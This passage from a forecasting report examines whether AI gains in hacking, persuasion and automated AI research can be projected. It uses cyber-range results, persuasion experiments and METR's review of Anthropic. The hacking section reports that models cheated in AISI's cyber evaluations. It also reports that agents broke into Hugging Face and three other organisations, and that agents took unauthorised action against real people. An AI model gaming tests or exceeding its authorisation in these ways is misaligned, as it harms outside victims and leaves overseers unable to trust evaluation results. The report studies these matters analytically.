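An earlier study by Lyptus's founder shows how wrong a projection can be when the test changes. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports measurements from June 2025 that gave a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of six minutes for the best models. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 18 minutes by February 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus then measured. The gap reflects a difference between the studies rather than unexpectedly fast progress, because running Lyptus's 5.7-month rate backwards from three hours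 puts the June 2025 models at about 70 minutes, more than ten times Peters's figure. One limitation Peters gives for the earlier work is that models had only one try per task. The two growth rates are close, which suggests that forecasters can compare rates across tests, but they need to take the starting level and the outcome from the same test.

### How the token budget changes the result

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates these trends, so that models from different years have the same budget. Until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the results, because many models soon lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a mistake. Working with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, AISI found that from November 2025 newer models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

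In AISI's summer comparison, the frontier's time horizon was roughly 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with roughly two hours at 2.5 million. The horizon also grew faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper. If the doubling time was 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, it would be 2.9 months at 50 million, and the horizon would grow 4.1-fold in six months instead of 2.4-fold.

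The limit has this effect because, as AISI found, the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore starts to matter for tasks of about an hour, which only the latest models have reached in this test. Because the limit holds back newer models much more than older ones, it makes progress look slower than it is.

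Lyptus found a similar effect. When it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured since 2024, the same gain would have taken ten months. However, according to an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. Some of the gain could therefore be luck, because the model got a second try at those tasks but didn't have to repeat the ones it had passed.

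The longest task in that summary takes an expert just under seven hours, and AISI's longest takes 12. Both high estimates, 10.5 hours and 14 hours, are therefore longer than any task in the test and depend on the shape of the fitted curve. The direction of the effect is much less uncertain than its size. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and about 8% of its isolated tasks were solved only by models that had at least 10 million.

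A projection of hacking ability therefore needs a stated token budget. A fixed low budget is useful for comparing models, but attackers can use as many tokens as they can afford, and that number grows as prices fall. The trend at 50 million tokens is more relevant for judging danger, though it covers only about a year of models.

### Why a range can show a sudden jump

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its results since then, including those from a joint test with its American counterpart, are as follows.

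| Model | Attempts that completed The Last Ones | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well below the best closed models. In the same assessment, the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones.

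AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Mythos Preview's progress on isolated challenges as continued improvement and its progress on ranges as significant. This difference can arise because the chances of failure compound over many steps. Suppose every step in an attack is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p then completes a 32-step attack with probability p^32. It finishes 3% of attempts at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 52% at 98%. Steady improvement in individual skills therefore leaves the completion rate near zero for a long time and then raises it quickly.

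Under the same assumptions, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a little over 95% success per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to just under 98%. That gain of about two percentage points would raise the completion rate from 21% to 46%. The actual counts, 0 and 3 out of 10, are lower but not far outside what chance would produce. Real ranges don't fully match these assumptions, since steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry after an error. One hard step can block all progress, as when the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial equipment.

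Irregular found the same pattern in its own tests. In its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models improve steadily over 18 months on isolated easy and medium-difficulty tasks. Its *Model Evaluation* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex was strong on separate skills but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces those scenarios, explains that models often fail to put tasks in the right order or to recover from their own errors. According to figures that Epoch AI collected, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on those scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5 completed 36.7%.

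Completion counts are therefore a poor basis for a projection, and ten attempts are too few to tell a small chance of success from none. A model that succeeds one time in five will fail all ten attempts in about 11% of tests. The difference between 3 and 6 completions for the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be partly chance. The average number of steps completed rises more smoothly, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the best US models in July, but it will soon reach the maximum of 32.

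### What the tests say about defended networks

AISI concluded from the range results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks without human help, once given access. It did not conclude the same about well-defended systems. Its ranges have no human defenders or defensive software, and they don't penalize a model for setting off alerts. In a real company, defenders alerted at step five could stop a 32-step attack.

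There is some evidence that alerts would matter. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested models on a larger set of ranges. The models exploited real weaknesses in web software and altered their attack code to get past the defences on individual machines. But they left warning signs when they faced defences, struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and varied widely between attempts. The paper concludes that they are far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

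Other features of the tests also push the scores up. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the evaluators in the joint test with Kimi K3 switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The US scores therefore measure what the models can do without safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less out of the models.

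RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of attack alone leave out defenders' use of AI. The effect on defence could be large. Epoch AI counted the serious weaknesses that 21 notable organisations recorded in their software while some companies were using Mythos Preview to look for them. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Spending may explain as much of this increase as the model's ability does, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting weaknesses but that its advance in finding them is unclear,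 so the seven-month lead should not be applied to hacking as a whole.

Real intrusions in 2026 show that AI agents can break into systems that were not built for testing. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* cites what appears to be the same case, a multi-day intrusion in which a swarm of agents crossed several security boundaries. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. AISI reported that agents in one of its routine tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

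These cases weaken the argument that models succeed only because test networks lack defences. But a success rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody has published how many comparable organisations the agents tried and failed to enter, or how well the victims had protected themselves. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents at once, so it can't be compared directly with a single model's attempt at a range. Detection of that attack worked only partly. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended and four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

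There is evidence that AI agents sometimes succeed against defended networks, but there is no series of measurements from which to project a trend. AISI said in April 2026 that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. It will have to test several generations of models on them before anyone can estimate a growth rate.

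## Can gains in persuasion be projected from past gains?

Gains in persuasion can be projected only roughly from past gains. Several large experiments show how far one conversation with an AI model moves people's opinions, but researchers have hardly ever run the same experiment on successive generations of models, so persuasion has no doubling time like those for software and hacking. The nearest substitute is the measured link between persuasiveness and training compute, which implies a gain of about half a percentage point in six months. Most experiments are too small to detect a gain that small, and one change in how a developer trains its model could outweigh it.

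### How experiments measure persuasion

Researchers pay people recruited online to rate their agreement with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a persuasive conversation with an AI model, one with a human, or a control group that gets neither. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If average agreement ends at 60 among people who talked to the AI and at 50 in the control group, the AI's effect is 10 percentage points. Some experiments measure behaviour instead, such as how much of a small bonus people give to charity.

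A persuasive effect measured on a 100-point scale can't keep doubling. Starting from 13 points, the third doubling would pass 100, and the limit is even lower for people who already agree with a statement.

The size of the effect also depends on the issue. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four chatbots on two American policy questions. They raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, but opposition to a $15 minimum wage by only 14. A software benchmark can keep the same tasks for years, but each new test of persuasion needs new participants, and public opinion may have changed since the last test. Two studies may therefore get different results because of the issues, the participants or the control group rather than the models.

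### Larger models and single messages

In spring 2024, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. Twenty-four models wrote 720 short messages on ten US political issues for an experiment with 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. In direct comparisons, the frontier models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

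A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, so it doesn't show that there is a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues based their argument for one on a second analysis, in which they scored the messages on whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Because the frontier models already had perfect scores, the researchers concluded that making models larger would soon stop making single messages more persuasive. They hadn't trained any of the models to persuade, and they acknowledged that such training could raise the ceiling.

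### Scale, training and prompts in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations instead of messages in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

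The experiments also compared different ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, commercially trained models only | 0.32 (not reliable) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
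| Second model picks the most persuasive reply, commercially trained models | 0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o probably used the same amount of compute and differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The picking method uses a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Personalisation, which many people had feared most, had the smallest of the reliable effects.

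### A six-month projection from compute

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. Using the gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase, the projection is:

gain in six months = 1.59 × log₁₀(5) × 0.5 = 0.56 points

Using the 95% interval for the effect of compute, the projected gain is 0.4 to 0.7 points. With the three- to fourfold annual growth in compute mentioned earlier, it falls to between 0.4 and 0.5 points. For commercially trained models, which most people use, the projected gain is about 0.1 points, with an interval that includes a loss.

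This calculation predicts no difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, yet the later one, which came out less than eight months after the earlier one, was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.1 points a year, growth in compute would take more than three years to produce the same gain.

Those 3.5 points come from a single pair of models, so they aren't a reliable estimate of the true rate. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were probably much larger than GPT-4o, but their effects were 10.5 and 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March version of GPT-4o. Post-training can evidently leave a larger model less persuasive. Outsiders can't see what developers change in post-training, so they can't tell in advance whether the next model will be more or less persuasive. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute plots persuasiveness against compute and expects future gains to come more from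 better post-training than from scale. The gains from scale, which forecasters can project, are therefore probably less important than those from post-training.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy questions. The researchers instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rely on information.

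| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, practice against the AI | 9.7 |
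| AI models | – | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement over their first attempt was too small to rule out chance.

The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues shortened its replies from an average of 294 words to about 55 and increased its response time from under a second to 92 seconds. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the effect on opinions.

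In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 points. The result matters because persuading someone to agree and persuading them to act can be quite different skills. But the experiment measured AI's lead over people at only one date, so it doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

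### Are newer models more persuasive?

The apparent rise from the best model's 11.8 points in early 2025 to the 13 points that AI averaged in the later experiments could come entirely from better prompting. The earlier figure averages over eight persuasion strategies, some of them poor, while the later experiments used only the one that had worked best. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues had already estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would reach 15.9 points.

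The later experiments also allow a rough comparison over time. The third took place about five months after the first two, when newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 were available. AI's average effect was 13.9 points in the first two experiments and about 13 points across all three. This shows no sign of a rise, though the participants may have changed along with the models.

Chen and colleagues came closest to repeating an experiment on new models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 in August 2025. In November they retested Grok 4 alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 on the same two issues. The raw results aren't comparable, because in November the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. But Grok 4 was tested both times, so the other models can be compared with it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2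 to 6.0 percentage points and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9, while OpenAI's model went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead.

All three changes point towards more persuasive models, but each has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, so chance could explain any one of them. They are also changes in the share of people who take a side, which can move more than average agreement does. A forecaster using only one prompt could have found a trend in either direction, depending on the prompt. With a plain instruction to persuade, the effect of OpenAI's models rose from 17 points for GPT-4.1 to 20 for GPT-5, but with the instruction to use information, it fell from 13 to 11.

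Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in a test of manipulation. The newer model used manipulative techniques more often, but there was no evidence that they worked better. The study had only 610 participants, so it would probably have missed a gain of one or two points.

The half-point projection would be hard to check even with much larger experiments. The comparisons between AI and human experts had about 1,000 conversations per human group and a margin of error of plus or minus 1.5 points. Cutting that margin to half a point would take about nine times as many conversations.

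### Is persuasion near a ceiling?

The case for a jump rests on methods that developers have barely used. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, and can keep talking for as long as the other person wants. The experiments in which a second model picked the replies tested the first idea. It worked well on open models but added little to commercially trained ones, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike. Hackenburg and colleagues consider their result a lower bound, since the second model could choose only among replies written with the same strategy. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of many conversations on one issue add up. If they do, an AI that talks to someone every week could have far more influence than a single session suggests.

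The 2024 prediction about single messages, however, has held up in the little evidence available. The 2025 results imply that a message from GPT-4o moved readers by about 7.2 points and one from GPT-4.5 by about 6.9, although GPT-4.5 probably used more than five times the compute. The two figures come from different sets of issues, so they can't rule out a small gain.

Conversations may have their own limit, reading speed, if AI persuades by supplying more information. Raising the number of claims from 12 to 37 added about 4 points. Another tripling might add 4 more, but the AI would then write roughly 5,300 words in a 14-minute conversation, more than most people could read in that time even if they typed no replies.

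Whether this limit matters depends on how persuasion works, and the studies disagree. Chen and colleagues rated 4,790 conversations and found that citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition, had the strongest association. This suggests a model could become more persuasive without writing more, but the result is a correlation, and a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already sounds convinced. The evidence from slowing the AI down is stronger because the researchers changed its output deliberately, but they changed its speed and length together, so the two effects can't be separated.

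In single text conversations, AI persuasion is more likely to improve slowly over the next six months than to jump. This forecast applies much less to voice, to long relationships with a chatbot, or to models trained specifically to persuade.

### From paid participants to real influence

Campaigns can't pay every voter to spend 14 minutes talking politics with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with advertising. On immigration, the chatbots moved support by 20 points and a campaign video moved it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and about 600 words of chatbot text. A campaign competing for people's attention might still get more from the video.

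The number of people reached can also matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. If a campaign gets 1% of voters to have one conversation each, and each conversation shifts that voter's opinion by 13 points, average opinion moves by 0.13 points. Half a year's projected progress would raise that to about 0.135 points, whereas reaching 2% of voters would double it.

Most of the effect then fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A conversation just before a vote could therefore matter much more than one the year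 before.

No one in these experiments argued for the other side, either. In a real campaign, opponents can answer with their own AI, and journalists can expose false claims. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With no rival or fact-checker to point out errors, participants in the later experiments could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

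When people consult AI for their own purposes, by contrast, the model has no instruction to persuade them. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, such research improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web did.

A model's influence also depends on which positions it will argue for, and that can change abruptly between versions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to persuade, even on topics such as mass murder and torture. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion on such topics in 35% of cases, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. These differences matter far more than half a point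 of persuasiveness to someone who wants to spread extreme views with a public chatbot.

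## Can gains in autonomous AI research be projected?

Forecasters can project scores on well-defined research tasks about as well as other benchmark results, but they can't yet predict with any precision how fast a laboratory will progress as AI does more of its research. METR investigated this inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence out of the published version of the report.

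Claims about AI's progress in research refer to four quantities that people often confuse.

| Quantity | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March |
| Share of research work that AI does | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February |
| Productivity of individual researchers | Anthropic staff said in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive |
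| Pace of a whole laboratory's progress | Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before |

Higher task scores don't necessarily speed up a laboratory's research, and research can speed up even while the laboratory's AI fails at most of the long tasks it attempts alone.

### From faster researchers to a faster laboratory

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes a twentieth of a week, but the other half of the job takes as long as before. If f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is the speed-up on that share, the researcher's overall speed-up is:

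S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With f at one half and s at 10, S is 1.8. If the code took no time, S would still be only 2.

The effect shrinks again between the researcher and the laboratory. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out the steps. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. A laboratory's models improve partly because it trains them with more computing power and partly because its researchers find better algorithms. Faster researchers affect only the algorithms. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and having better ideas doesn't give them more chips. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The rate of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of the researchers' speed-up, L. If algorithms accounted for a share w of the laboratory's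 earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, then:

laboratory's speed-up = (1 − w) + w × √L

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which corresponds to a w between one half and two-thirds. The table uses one half.

| Researchers' speed-up (L) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Laboratory's speed-up |
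|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 |

If every researcher in the laboratory coded ten times as fast, as in the example above, the laboratory would progress only 17% faster. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the laboratory's speed-up corresponds to a 2.6-fold to 25-fold speed-up of its researchers.

Cotra adds that a faster laboratory uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers then need an ever larger speed-up to keep the laboratory at its new pace. She therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about ten times as fast to sustain a doubling, but calls the figure very uncertain.

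The square root is an assumption. Some economists think experiments limit research much more strictly, so that extra labour soon stops helping. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from labour already rules out the strict versions of this view, though a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. His argument depends on METR's central estimate. If the true figure is 1.3, and part of that does not come from AI, a fairly strict limit remains possible.

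### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, after working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

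Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to information. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it covered ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, measures of training efficiency, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

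The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

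Anthropic had recently published lower figures itself. The system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, thezvi reports. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included newer, unreleased models. The two figures therefore describe much the same trend with different amounts of data. The extra models also matter for the trend's shape, because with only the public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate.

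METR's overall conclusion covers a wider range than the confidence interval for the slope. Most of the project's staff came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the team had some disagreements. At 1.9 times that rate, the next six months would bring roughly 11 months' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The projection is 9 to 17 months' worth with METR's confidence interval and 8 to 18 with its wider range. These projections assume that the faster rate stays constant.

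METR judges that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier rate, it would still progress at 1.2 times that rate without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. METR thinks that causes other than AI, though not faster growth in training compute, probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being the cause, because the acceleration began at about the point when Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

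Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mostly by assisting them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life", or early signs that such contributions could come soon.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

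### How reliable is the 1.9 figure?

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, different benchmarks, and some models left out. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez says almost all of them were close to two. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

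The philosopher Toby Ord reached the same figure with a different method. Rodriguez reports Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the fitted line allows for such a jump, the slope after October 2025 is only about 1.4 times the earlier one. Anthropic's numbers from the spring give this some support. The company fitted a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months' progress, but the later Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

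The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1.4, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because the interval describes the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data, and Ord objects to the analysis itself. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in the published version. According to Rodriguez, METR said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli partly checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the check convinced him.

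The index could overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and AI may be improving faster at these than at messier work. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. But METR points out that models' mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even as AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. The scores may therefore understate progress in mathematics.

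Small differences in this ratio matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning level. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below that level. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, and METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

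### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. The conclusions depended heavily on the removed material, which included a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

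Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, since faster competitors would increase the risk METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, as McCandlish acknowledged, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks.

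An outsider can fit a trend to the public scores of Anthropic's released models, as Tadepalli did. Once Anthropic releases the newer models, independent testers can also check whether they are as capable as METR's chart implies. The 80% attribution is much harder to check. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for it are redacted, and no benchmark shows whether a person or an AI found the improvement behind a score. The missing bottlenecks are also hard to check, because only Anthropic knows how much computing power its experiments need.

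Bot Mutiny also lists problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capability research, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. These problems don't show that the conclusions are wrong, but the public has to rely unusually heavily on METR's judgement. The same was true of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a staff survey.

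### What staff say about their own productivity

The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even earlier, the median estimate among heavy users was a factor of two, according to an Anthropic system card cited by the forum commenter wunan.

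These answers are a poor basis for a projection, even though they seem to show a steep trend. METR called the October polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. In a review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, wording and framing of an earlier staff survey. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, raised similar concerns in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* about an estimate that Mythos made staff four times as productive. It wanted Anthropic to say what question it had asked and how long people had spent answering it.

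Even careful answers can overstate the gains from AI, because a large increase in speed may add little value. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey of AI users. For example, a researcher might ask Claude for ten extra charts that would have taken a day to draw by hand. AI has saved a day by the speed measure, but the researcher would never have spent a day on those charts, so their value may equal a few minutes of the researcher's time.

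The amount of code staff produce is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), speaking for himself rather than METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If agents write longer code than people do, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before, the true gain is smaller.

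Cotra notes that the 12-fold estimate agrees surprisingly well with her guess of ten, but this is weak support for either number. If Ord's 1.4 is right, researchers need to be only 3.2 times as fast under the formula above, so staff could be overestimating their gains almost fourfold while the laboratory still speeds up noticeably.

### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research work Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate it could also change the result.

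A six-month projection of this share depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. A straight line, which adds another 25 percentage points, gives 51% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through 1% and 26% gives 92%. Multiplying by 26 again would give 676%, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 100%. With only two published points and a starting value given as "under 1%", the data can't show which curve is right. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His projection is slower than the S-curve and, at least at first, close to the straight line.

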